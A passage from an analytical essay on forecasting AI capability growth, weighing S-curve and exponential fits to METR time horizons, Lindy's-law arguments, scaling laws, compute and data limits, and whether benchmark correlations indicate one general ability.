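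Ge and colleagues also compare the curves by their mean squared error in minutes. The single S-curve scores 27 and METR's exponential 340. The two-part formula scores 204 if the parts are S-curves and 2,875 if they are exponentials. The single S-curve was bound to do well, since it is the only one they chose by this criterion. The errors of the two forecasts built from exponentials differ more than eightfold on the same 15 points, which suggests that the scores reflect the fitting method as much as the shape. Ge and colleagues say that the comparison isn't fair. They add that their formula has more adjustable numbers than METR's line, and that they scored every curve on the data they had used to fit it.

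Later models are a fairer test. A logistic curve reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point, here around June 2025, so the ceiling is about twice the horizon of models released around then. The forum user tdko lists horizons of 1 hour 32 minutes for o3, released in April, and 1 hour 50 minutes for xAI's Grok 4, released in July. Half the ceiling is then about 100 minutes, and the ceiling is a little over three hours.

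In December 2025, before the paper appeared, METR published a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which is above the S-curve's ceiling. The paper does not include this model among its 15. In February 2026, METR put Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, more than three times the ceiling. The confidence interval for that estimate is wide, but even its lower end, 5.3 hours, is well above the ceiling.

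The forecast with separate curves for base models and reasoning has done somewhat better, though not well. METR's long-run trend would have reached roughly six hours by June 2026. The forecast puts the reasoning curve at half its ceiling then, so the combined horizon could not go much above twice that length, or about 12 hours. Opus 4.6 had already reached that level four months before June, and in METR's November update the newest models finish tasks that take about a work week. The November figure is less certain, so it is weaker evidence against this forecast than Opus 4.6 is against the single S-curve.

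None of this refutes the idea that AI progress follows an S-curve, because anyone can refit the curve with a higher ceiling each time a model overshoots the old one. But forecasters can't use a ceiling that moves with each new model to predict when growth will stop. They have to base that estimate on something other than the trend, such as limits on money or chips.

For the version at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Ge and colleagues replaced the question in their title with the claim that AI capabilities "are not increasing exponentially". The abstract of this version, *Position*, repeats the claim that the inflection point has passed and adds a call for more rigorous ways to evaluate AI forecasts, but it doesn't mention the models that overshot the curve.

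Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) applies one such method. Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to the earlier part of each data set and scored them mainly on how well they predicted the following six months. It then moved the cut-off forward and repeated the test. On METR's horizons, the ECI and an index of mathematics benchmarks, separate trends for reasoning models and other models scored best, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. A fourth measure, built from unusual machine-learning tasks, showed no acceleration. These results support Ge and colleagues' idea that reasoning is a distinct source of growth. They give no sign that it is running out, but Epoch AI didn't test for a plateau directly, because it didn't fit an S-curve.

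### Trends that forecasters expected to flatten

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied to Ge and colleagues in May 2026 with *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that all exponentials eventually become S-curves but sees no reason why this should happen just when someone analyses them. He ranks Ge and colleagues' S-curve first among three cases in which forecasters expected a trend to bend too early. The International Energy Agency's *World Energy Outlook* ranks second for forecasting year after year that solar installations would level off, when they kept growing. The United Nations ranks third for repeatedly projecting that the decline in various countries' birth rates would slow, when it continued at the same pace.

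These cases show that forecasters can make the same mistake for years when they feel that a trend has gone on long enough. They don't show how often trends continue, because Alexander chose only errors in one direction. The same essay describes one trend that did stop, the airspeed record, which rose through three or four generations of engine, from propellers to turbojets and ramjets, and then levelled off at about 3,500 kilometres per hour. Someone who had extended the curve from the middle of that rise would have badly overestimated later speeds.

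Alexander's main advice is to model the process behind a trend. A good engineer could have worked out the limit of a ramjet, and an economist could have seen that no country would pay for its successor. Alexander also cites epidemics, which can be forecast from how fast a disease spreads, how soon people recover and how many are still susceptible. Castro and colleagues show that even a correct model of an epidemic gives only probabilities for when it will peak, so Alexander's example is too optimistic about timing. In AI, forecasters know a good deal about the cost of data centres but much less about why scaling works.

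### The rule that a trend lasts as long again

For trends that nobody understands, Alexander proposes Lindy's law as a default, which says that a trend will last about as long as it already has. Counting from 2019, the AI trend had lasted seven years by 2026, so by this rule it should last about another seven. Alexander puts the chance that it ends within two years at 22%.

The figure comes from assuming that the present is equally likely to fall at any point in the trend's life. A seven-year-old trend that ends within two years has a total life of less than nine years, so more than 7/9 of it is already over. The chance that the present falls in the last 2/9 of the trend's life is 2/9, or about 22%. In general, a trend of age A lasts at least another t years with probability A / (A + t). This equals one half when t equals A, so the median remaining life of a seven-year-old trend is seven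 years.

Seven years is the median remaining life under this formula, not the average, though Alexander uses both words. The average is infinite, because a few trends last extremely long. For the average remaining life to equal the age, survival has to fall off more steeply. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), a paper on how long signals from alien technology might last, contains the derivation. With this steeper decline, the chance of surviving two more years is (7/9)², so the chance that the trend ends within two years rises from 22% to about 40%. The median falls to 2.9 years.

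The physicist Carlton Caves has a more basic objection. The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott had promoted the same formula in 1993 and applied it to the Berlin Wall, Broadway plays and the human species. Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, shows that the argument from a random moment works only for someone who doesn't know how old the process is. Once the age is known, the forecast depends on how long processes of that kind tend to last:

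P(at least t more years) = S(A + t) / S(A)

Here S(x) is the chance, judged beforehand, that such a process reaches age x. The result matches Gott's formula only if S is inversely proportional to age, so that half of the processes that reach any given age also reach twice that age. Caves concludes that the formula suits only phenomena with no identifiable time scale.

One of Gott's predictions shows how a known time scale can improve a forecast. In 1996 Gott applied the rule to the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that had last won the World Series in 1917 and would next win it in 2005. The rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. Assuming that they were as likely to win each season as any other club gives 26%.

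The AI trend has time scales too. By Gott's formula, a seven-year-old trend has a 5% chance of lasting another 133 years. At METR's long-run rate, that would be more than 220 further doublings, which no physical process could sustain. Caves made a similar complaint in an earlier critique, *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age*, where he objected that the rule gave the journal *Nature* a one-in-20 chance of publishing for another 2,337 years. The absurd long-range forecast shows that the assumption behind the two-year figure is false for AI, though the figure itself may still be right. Forecasters should instead use what is known about budgets, chips and data.

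The start date has an even larger effect. Alexander says the rule applies to the time since a trend last changed, and he counts from 2019, the conventional start of the scaling era. But according to METR's and Epoch AI's figures, the trend last changed in 2024, with reasoning models. The table shows the chance that the trend ends within two years of 2026 under both versions of the rule.

| Start of the trend | Age in 2026 | If the median remaining life equals the age | If the average remaining life equals the age |
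|---|---|---|---|
| 2010, modern deep learning | 16 years | 11% | 21% |
| 2017, the network design behind today's language models | 9 years | 18% | 33% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2024, reasoning models | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

The rule's results range from 11% to 75%, so it can't serve as a neutral default. A trend can also end without reaching a plateau. The change in 2024 made growth faster, and the next one could take the doubling time from four months back to seven, which would push back a forecast's dates without stopping progress.

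The rule still works as a challenge to people who are certain growth is about to stop. Alexander asks them either to offer a model of AI progress or to explain why they expect a trend they don't understand to end so soon. Ge and colleagues do offer a model, in which continued growth depends on another breakthrough.

### Whether new methods will arrive in time

Ge and colleagues read METR's forecast as a prediction that new breakthroughs will keep sustaining the exponential trend. They grant that breakthroughs have been common in the past decade but see "no guarantee" that this will continue. Alexander addresses the question in a later essay, *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, aimed at people who think AGI must be far off because it needs a new paradigm. The deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun, for instance, expects AGI to come from deep learning but not from language models.

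Alexander lists the main discoveries behind current models:

- neural networks in the 1950s
- networks with several layers in 1967
- modern deep learning in 2010
- the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017
- chatbots trained on human feedback in 2022
- reasoning and extra computing at answer time in 2024

The duration rule can then be used to estimate when the next one will arrive. The transformer was nine years old in 2026, so the median wait for an equally important advance is nine years. Setting A / (A + t) to 75% gives t = A/3, so there is a 25% chance that it arrives within three years. For an advance as large as deep learning, the median wait is 16 years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within about five. Someone who is sure that AGI needs such an advance should still take seriously the possibility that it arrives around 2030.

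This argument has all the weaknesses of the rule, and the list adds another. Anyone can arrange past successes into a sequence in hindsight, and the length of the list depends on what counts as a landmark. The list also has a 43-year gap, from 1967 to 2010. Alexander replies that AI now has far more researchers, and will soon have AI systems to help them, so the next wait should if anything be shorter than the rule suggests. More researchers do help, but they may already have found the easiest ideas. Alexander answers that these two effects tend to cancel out in practice, which would leave the waits about as long as before.

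In Ge and colleagues' model, a new method as productive as reasoning would keep the exponential going, even if it were a smaller advance than the transformer. The two latest advances on Alexander's list came five and two years after the ones before them. Ge and colleagues' dates also suggest that a replacement can arrive in time, since o1-preview came out two months before the fitted inflection point of the base curve. This is only one example, and the inflection date comes from a model that has not forecast well. But the example fits Alexander's claim that AI companies have little reason to risk an untried method while scaling works and would quickly turn to the many existing proposals if it stopped working. Alexander expects "a few months of confusion" followed by growth at the old rate, which would push a forecast date back only by the length of the interruption.

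The airspeed record supports both sides. For decades, a better type of engine took over when the previous one reached its limits, so a forecast of a plateau based on the propeller's limits would have been wrong. Then the replacements stopped because nobody had enough reason to pay for the next one. Companies now have a very strong reason to pay for the next AI method, which makes a long gap less likely than it was between 1967 and 2010. That reason could weaken if further progress became much more expensive or brought in less money than investors expect.

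## What growth in computing buys

Computing is AI companies' main expense when they want a better model. A forecaster who knows how much more capable extra computing makes a model, and how fast the supply of computing can grow, can test premise 2 without relying on the shape of the trend line.

### Scaling laws

In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained models of many sizes and found that the error in predicting text falls along a smooth power law:

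L = k × C^(−0.05)

Here L is the error, usually called the loss, C is the training compute and k is a constant. Doubling the compute reduces the error by about 3.4% (2^(−0.05) ≈ 0.966). Halving the error takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much compute (2^20).

Kaplan's group had advised developers to spend most of their extra computing on larger models. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected this advice, finding that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Researchers call this rule Chinchilla scaling, after the model Hoffmann's group trained to test it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes the earlier mistake partly to the small size of the models Kaplan's group used.

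Hoffmann's formula also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and only the error above that floor can be reduced. Kaplan's formula has no floor, so it treats all the error as reducible. Gundlach and colleagues use a floor of 1.9 for their own models. With that floor, a fall in the loss from 6 to 3, which takes a million times the computing on Kaplan's chart, cuts the reducible error from 4.1 to 1.1. That is almost two halvings, so each halving would still take a little over a thousand times the computing.

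### Reliable progress or falling returns

Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, considers these returns very poor. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he notes that GPT-3 used about 70 times as much computing as GPT-2, and GPT-4 about 70 times as much as GPT-3. Each step brought a clear improvement, but in most fields people would expect far more from 70 times the resources. Computer scientists would rarely call a problem tractable if the computing it required rose with the 20th power of the desired quality. Better algorithms reduce the computing needed by a factor of about three each year, but on Ord's account they don't improve the exponent.

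Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, now head of Anthropic, were impressed by the same curves. A company that knows roughly what error a larger model will reach can commit money before training it, which is much harder when progress depends on someone having a clever idea. Ord explains that a big company could afford even a model needing thousands of times the resources of the largest experiment until then, and that it might be worth the price if it could replace a large share of human labour.

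The two sides agree about the curve. Ord accepts that progress per year has been impressive, but he is judging progress per unit of resources, which looks bad. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he said the scaling law does hold over many orders of magnitude but is "a pretty bad scaling relationship".

### How falling returns can produce an exponential trend

If the time horizon h follows a power law in computing C, h = k × C^γ, and computing grows g-fold a year, then the horizon grows g^γ-fold a year. This growth is exponential for any positive γ, even if returns fall steeply, as long as computing keeps growing exponentially.

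As a rough illustration that ignores better algorithms, suppose computing grows 4.5-fold a year and horizons grow 3.3-fold, equivalent to METR's long-run doubling time of seven months. The exponent γ is then log 3.3 / log 4.5, or about 0.79, so doubling the computing makes the horizon 73% longer. If computing only doubled each year, horizons would grow 73% a year, and their doubling time would rise from seven months to about 15. *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* found a similar exponent of about 0.70, though its author now doubts that it applies to reasoning models.

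Under Kaplan's law, with its exponent of 0.05, 4.5-fold annual growth in computing lowers prediction error by only about 7% a year. This can be consistent with an exponent of 0.79 because a long task gives a model many chances to fail, so small gains in reliability allow much longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of finishing a 69-step task, and raising its accuracy to 99.5% doubles that length to 138 steps.

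Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, reach a similar result with a model that includes algorithmic progress. In their model, the horizon depends on effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers need computing to run the experiments that lead to better algorithms, so slower growth in computing also slows algorithmic progress. Since OpenAI's computing and the horizons METR measured had both grown at steady rates, the model implies that the two growth rates are proportional, so if computing takes twice as long to double, the horizon does too.

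To check this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in the same family share their algorithms, so differences in computing should explain most of the differences in horizon. A single exponent for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation, although the curve levelled off slightly at the top. They then applied OpenAI's spending forecasts, in which growth in computing slows from about 2028. This moved the projected date of a one-month horizon from 2029 to 2033. At 80% reliability, the projected date was seven years later than on the simple trend.

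Horizons have since grown faster than both forecasts predicted. A work week is about two doublings short of a working month, so even the simple trend would not have reached a work week before late 2027. The newest models METR has tested reached it in November 2026. The proportional relation could still hold from this higher starting point, but computing didn't grow faster after 2024, so something else must have shortened the doubling time.

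### Algorithms and data

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Software progress is harder to measure. It is usually defined as the yearly fall in the computing needed to reach a fixed level of performance, whether through better algorithms or better data. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses one estimate, based on 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023, that this requirement halved every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold gain each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, Anson Ho argues that such estimates miss most of the gains made after pretraining. Ho's best guess is a tenfold gain each year, with an 80% interval from twofold to 50-fold.

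Because gains in computing and software multiply each other, each one's share of progress depends on the logarithm of its growth rate. With fivefold growth in computing and tenfold growth in software, software's share is 59%. With Ho's interval, it could be from 30% to 71%. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* (2025) estimated it at 55%.

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, give computing a much larger share. They used the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, to separate the effects of training compute, release date and developer. At the frontier, computing explained 80–90% of performance. Algorithmic progress shared across the industry multiplied effective compute by only 7.5 in about two years. Efficiency mattered much more for small models. The compute that major developers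 needed to score 15% fell 50-fold.

Some of the disagreement comes from which models Mertens and colleagues compared. Their frontier runs from Meta's Llama 2 70B to OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a nearly 5,000-fold increase in computing, while Epoch AI's trend implies an increase of only about 25-fold in two years. Starting from such a small model makes computing look more important. The data also end in March 2025, so they cover little of the period when reasoning models sped up the trend.

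Dividing progress between computing and algorithms may be a mistake, since some algorithms yield large gains only at scale. Earlier research had estimated that algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed one innovation at a time from a small transformer and could account for less than a tenfold gain. They then trained transformers and LSTMs, an older network design, at several scales. By Ho's reading of their chart, the transformer's advantage grew from about sixfold to 26-fold as training compute rose 30-fold. When the team extrapolated to the large models of 2023, the switches to transformers and to Chinchilla scaling accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale.

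The 88% is shaky because the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude, but the finding suggests that much of what looks like new discovery may be a few old ideas that help more as computing grows. That part of algorithmic progress would slow if growth in computing slowed, which matters for forecasts. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) analyzes an extreme case in which a better algorithm adds nothing until developers have enough computing to exploit it.

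Ho suspects that better data explains more of the gains than better algorithms do. Developers have moved from raw web pages to carefully filtered text, much of it written by AI, and they tailor it to the tasks they care about. OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions on data. Models also improved during 2025 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain by algorithms that depend on scale. GPT-5 used less training compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)*.

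### Whether the faster pace is a one-time gain

The most likely cause of the faster pace since 2024 is reinforcement learning, which initially used very little computing. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used 3.75% as much computing on reinforcement learning for its R1-Zero model as on pretraining, according to *Predictable GRPO* (2026). OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning computing more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

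From such a base, reinforcement learning can at first grow quickly without adding much to the total cost of training. If it costs 3.75% as much as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total by only a third. Another tenfold increase makes the total about three and a half times as large. After that, reinforcement learning can hardly grow faster than the whole budget. In May 2025, Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* estimated that it might reach this limit within a year and then grow about fourfold a year, along with total training compute.

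Ord adds that reinforcement learning uses computing very inefficiently. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's published results that it takes 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much computing per answer. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), Ord sees room for about another tenfold increase before reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, and another tenfold after that. Ord expects "appreciable slowing" from 2027, and guesses that computing will then matter about half as much to AI progress as it has since 2020.

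If this is right, METR's doubling time could return from 3.6 months to about seven, but the extra progress would remain. Two years at the faster pace give about three more doublings than two years at the old one, so the trend would stay nearly two years ahead of where it would otherwise have been.

So far the slowdown hasn't come. Epoch AI estimated that reinforcement learning might have reached its limit by mid-2026, but METR's doubling time was still about 3.6 months in November. This is weak evidence against the one-time-gain argument, because companies rarely disclose how much computing they use for reinforcement learning, and the limit may have arrived later. Ord's forecast for 2027 is still untested.

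Better pretraining can also make reinforcement learning more productive. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that a model with better pretraining reaches higher scores from the same amount of reinforcement learning, and that more pretraining data makes those scores rise faster. Larger pretraining runs could therefore sustain the gains after the easy growth in computing for reinforcement learning ends.

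Epoch AI found a one-off jump in performance when reasoning models arrived, followed by a steeper trend. The jump is easy to explain as a one-time gain, but the steeper trend can be explained that way only if it flattens once reinforcement learning's share of the budget stops growing. Ord accepts that a new way of using computing could then take over, as in the stacked S-curves of the previous section, but sees no guarantee that one will arrive in time.

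### The cost of each answer

Developers can also use more computing each time a model works on a task. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that since GPT-2, model size has grown 4,000-fold and the amount of text a model generates per task about 100,000-fold. Over seven years, that is roughly threefold and fivefold a year, respectively. If the cost of a task grows faster than the horizon, METR's chart shows what AI can do when cost is almost no constraint, and practical use will lag further and further behind.

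Ord tested this with a METR chart that plots horizons against spending. At its most economical, o3 cost about $40 for each hour of human work it replaced, and Grok 4 cost 40 cents. But at its full horizon of an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour, compared with $120 for a human engineer. Models with longer horizons tended to cost more per hour. Ord calls this moderate evidence and warns that METR only estimated the prices of the OpenAI models.

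*AI's capability improvements haven't come from it getting…*, a reply to Ord, uses METR's records of individual attempts. It finds that successful attempts at tasks near a model's horizon cost about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share has not risen as models improved. It argues that Ord's method inflates costs because it divides the spending limit by the model's 50% horizon, although the limit has to cover the longest tasks the model solves, some of which are much longer than that horizon. GPT-5 solved tasks of one to two hours for a median of $1.29, while Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 to reach a horizon in that range.

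The reply has the better data. Its 3% figure counts only successes, which are probably the cheaper attempts. But including failures raises costs mainly for OpenAI's early reasoning models and produces no upward trend. Horizons also double about every three months when the cost of each task is capped at 1/32 of the human price. Rising cost per task therefore doesn't seem to explain METR's trend. Abilities that are expensive at first also get cheaper quickly, according to Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?*.

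### Money, chips, power and data

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) put capital spending by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion for 2026, and even that did not buy enough computing to meet demand. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) put the figure for the whole industry at close to $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output.

The leading developers have increased their computing faster than the industry as a whole because they started with a small share of the total. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15–20% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their computing each year while the world total triples, they will have about 80% within five years. From then on, they can grow only as fast as the total. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year. Epoch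 AI considers this feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

Anthropic's spending on computing is still growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. But growth in the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to 2.5-fold a year since. Performance per dollar improves by only 49% a year, so most of that growth comes from spending more.

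Securing power and building data centres also take time. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025, and the company expects to pass ten gigawatts in 2027. A gigawatt site takes about two years to build. Developers have also made training runs longer, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that growth could slow after 2027 if training runs stop getting longer.

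Ord thinks high-quality text for pretraining is running out too. Developers are partly replacing it with AI-written text and reinforcement learning tasks. According to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), the data supplier Scale AI reported in February 2026 that nearly half of its new projects for model training involved such tasks. Stronger models help prepare this material, so progress can speed up even while each improvement takes more total work.

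The table extends the earlier illustration to slower growth in computing. One column assumes that all progress depends on computing. The other assumes that software also improves threefold a year however fast computing grows, which gives effective compute an exponent of 0.46.

| Growth in computing per year | Doubling time if everything depends on computing | Doubling time if software improves threefold a year regardless |
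|---|---|---|
| 4.5 times (the assumed past rate) | 7 months | 7 months |
| 2.5 times (recent growth in chip sales) | 11 months | 9 months |
| 2 times | 15 months | 10 months |
| 1.49 times (constant spending on better chips) | 26 months | 12 months |

If Gundlach and colleagues are right that algorithmic gains depend on scale, the middle column is the better guide. If Ho is right that most of the gains come from data, the last column may be better, provided developers can keep improving their data without much more computing. Progress continues in every row, and Epoch AI sees no reason to expect a "wall" if growth in computing slows around 2029.

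These limits matter more for forecasts with more distant targets. At the November rate, horizons would pass a working month in mid-2027, before most of these limits apply. Moss's 125-year horizon is more than 12 doublings beyond a work week, so a slowdown in 2029 could delay it by years.

Limits on computing can help predict when a slowdown will come, but they don't show that the ability companies are buying is narrow. Ord suspects, much as Bach does, that the huge inputs hide weaknesses in how models learn, but an inefficient method can still produce a general ability. Supporters of the general-ability and narrow-gains views could accept every row of the table and still disagree about what a model with a one-month horizon in software could do in any other job.

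## General ability or many separate skills

METR's tasks come mostly from software, but forecasters use them to predict when a system will arrive that could also manage a hospital ward or negotiate a treaty. That inference relies on premise 3, and its soundness depends on whether current AI systems succeed because of one broad ability or because developers have built each skill separately.

### The case for one general ability

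In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argues that the same pattern has recurred several times in 70 years of AI research. Researchers build their own knowledge of a field into a program, which helps for a while and then stops helping. Eventually a simpler method that can use far more computing overtakes it. The chess machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Something similar happened in Go about 20 years later, and in speech recognition and computer vision. Sutton concludes that researchers should favor search and learning, because these methods keep improving as computing gets cheaper.

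Sutton's essay, which people often cite in support of the general-ability view, is about methods, and a general method can produce a narrow skill. The machine that beat Kasparov, one of his best examples, could only play chess.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis*, an essay prompted by the release of GPT-3 in 2020, the pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that training larger networks can produce general abilities. According to the strong form of the hypothesis, once developers have a network design that scales, they need only train ever larger versions of it on enough varied data. More sophisticated behaviour will then emerge because it is the easiest way to do well on all of that data.

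Gwern explains this with the error of a model that predicts text one character at a time, measured in bits per character. Random guessing has an error of 8 bits. The error falls to about 5 once the model has learned which letters are common, and to between 3 and 4 once it has learned to spell. Its sentences start to make sense at around 2 bits, and somewhere between 1 and 2 they sound human for a few lines. People have an error of about 0.7 bits.

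Once a model has learned the easy patterns, its remaining errors are mostly about meaning, such as writing about a dead character as if they were alive. These errors are rare, so fixing them barely lowers the average loss. Guessing at random between "he" and "she" adds one bit to the loss, which is less than 0.02 bits per character in a 73-character sentence. But the model can only improve by getting these cases right, and for that it has to learn what the text is about. Memorising is not enough. A network can store tens of thousands of sums, but the internet contains many more, and at some point a general procedure for addition takes up less room than the list.

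GPT-3 was the main evidence for general ability. It was 117 times larger than GPT-2 and could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions without further training, which nobody had designed it to do.

Gwern also lists reasons for doubt. The argument shows that a near-perfect predictor of text would have to be intelligent, but not that real training will produce one. Training might require more text than exists, or the model might use all its capacity on surface detail. The philosophers Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2024), in *Is the Scaling Hypothesis Falsifiable?*, add that the strong form of the hypothesis can't be tested, because it doesn't predict which abilities will emerge or when. This is a serious gap for forecasters, since the hypothesis could be true and still give no date for AGI.

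Results from 2026 are much stronger than any available to Gwern. According to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), the company's GPT-5.6 Sol has proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem in mathematics, and beaten the video game Pokémon FireRed. People use the same general-purpose model for ordinary questions.

### Why one number predicts many scores

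Individual feats are easy to cherry-pick, so supporters also point to scores across many benchmarks. Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI finds a median rank correlation of 0.73, where 1 would mean that two tests rank the models identically. The median is 0.79 for pairs of tests in the same category, such as two mathematics tests, and still 0.68 for pairs in different categories.

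The ECI compresses this pattern into a single number for each model. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, give the underlying formula:

score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is the logistic function, which METR also uses. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. On the original scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65. If a benchmark had D = 2 and α = 3, the formula would give GPT-4 a score of σ(−1.2), or 23%, and GPT-5 a score of σ(1.95), or 88%.

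Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It explained 71% of the variation on average on benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% on those with more than 40. The capability number also predicted METR's time horizons. A line fitted to about 60% of the models that METR had tested explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon among the rest. Single benchmarks explained a median of 62%, and the software test SWE-bench Verified predicted horizons less accurately than guessing the average. A broad index therefore predicted performance on long software tasks better than a software test did, which is a point in favour of the general-ability view, though few models had been given both kinds of test.

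Another way to look for a shared factor is principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible. The share captured by this first component varies a good deal between studies:

- about half, in the data behind the ECI, according to Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*
- 79% for 96 model configurations on 12 benchmarks, as Zhu (2026) reports in *One Capability or Many?*
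- 90% for 19 models on five benchmarks, as Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*

*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies a related method, factor analysis, to 156 models' results on ten benchmarks, and the first factor accounts for 75% of the variation in scores. In tests of people, the first component typically accounts for 40–60%, and psychologists call it *g*, for general intelligence.

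Krakauer warns against reading too much into the parallel. Psychologists have argued for a century about whether *g* is a single capacity that causes people to do well on many tests or just a convenient summary of the fact that they do. Scores will correlate even without such a capacity if each test draws on a different but overlapping sample of many small abilities.

In Epoch AI's data, the second component separates models that are good at long tasks that use software tools from models that are good at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author immediately recognised this as the difference between Anthropic's Claude and everyone else's models. Anthropic had concentrated on programming agents, and its models didn't become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product. Epoch AI counts this as a little evidence for separate skills.

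### A shared trend would look the same

Epoch AI describes two worlds that fit the scores about equally well. In the "deep" world one ability governs all the tests, and anything that raises it raises every score. In the "contingent" world the abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one.

It is hard to tell a general ability from separate skills that improve together, because both can produce strongly correlated benchmark scores. Suppose that 12 benchmarks test 12 unrelated skills, and that each score is the sum of a trend, which depends on the model's release date and budget, and a part specific to that skill. If the trend accounts for 80% of the variation in every score, any two benchmarks will have a correlation of 0.8, and the first principal component will capture (1 + 11 × 0.8) / 12, or 82%, of the total variation. Zhu's 12 real benchmarks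 give nearly the same results, with an average correlation of 0.79 and a first component that captures 79%.

One remedy is to remove the trend and see what remains. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, did this for model size, using a large set of openly available models. The dominant factor in their scores was largely a proxy for size. According to Zhu's summary of the thesis, removing the effect of size lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48. Zhu removed the effect of release date instead, because companies rarely publish the size of their best models. The main factor's share of the variation that the benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%. With only 96 configurations, the true fall could be anywhere from zero to 33 percentage points.

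Quite a lot of the correlation remains after correcting for date and size, which seems to support the idea of a general ability. But both corrections are imperfect. Later models are better, so correcting for date removes some of the general ability along with the trend. Models of the same age also differ in how much their developers spent on training across all skills. Date and size only partly capture this difference, so it may explain some of the remaining correlation.

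Zhu also tested how well the other 11 benchmarks predict a model's score on a held-out benchmark that imitates paid work. The plain average of the 11 scores explained 77% of the variation, and three separate factors explained 81%. So a single number misses some structure, but not much, and the three factors' advantage disappeared when Zhu used a different family of prediction methods.

Krakauer reports that the shared factor has weakened since reasoning models arrived. On four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024 to 64% for those released after September 2024. This would fit the narrow-gains view well, since reasoning training helps with mathematics more than with recalling facts. But the later group contains only four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that the result is only descriptive.

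To tell whether models have a general ability or many separate skills, researchers can train a model on one kind of task and check its scores on unrelated tasks. If those scores rise too, the tasks draw on a shared ability. If only the trained score rises, the correlation between benchmark scores came from developers improving many skills in parallel. Epoch AI proposes an easier test, which is to find a benchmark that measures something unusual and check whether scores on it still track the general factor. But people outside the AI companies can't tell what is unusual for a model, because they don't know what was in its training data.

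*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) describes an experiment that gave all the models the same preparation, letting each practise on the benchmark's own questions before taking the test. Two sets of mathematics problems had ranked the models quite differently, but after this practice the rankings agreed much better. In this case, unequal practice had been hiding a shared ability. This counts against the view that targeted training creates the correlation, but both tests were of mathematics, so the shared ability may be limited to mathematics.

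Which world is real matters for forecasts even if every score keeps rising. Epoch AI expects broad improvement in both worlds, as long as funding continues. But in the contingent world, developers have to pay for each gain on each benchmark, and progress in software does not improve a work skill that nobody has trained for.

### What the critics think is missing

The narrow-gains view is really a family of positions, and some of its members disagree with one another about what AI needs.

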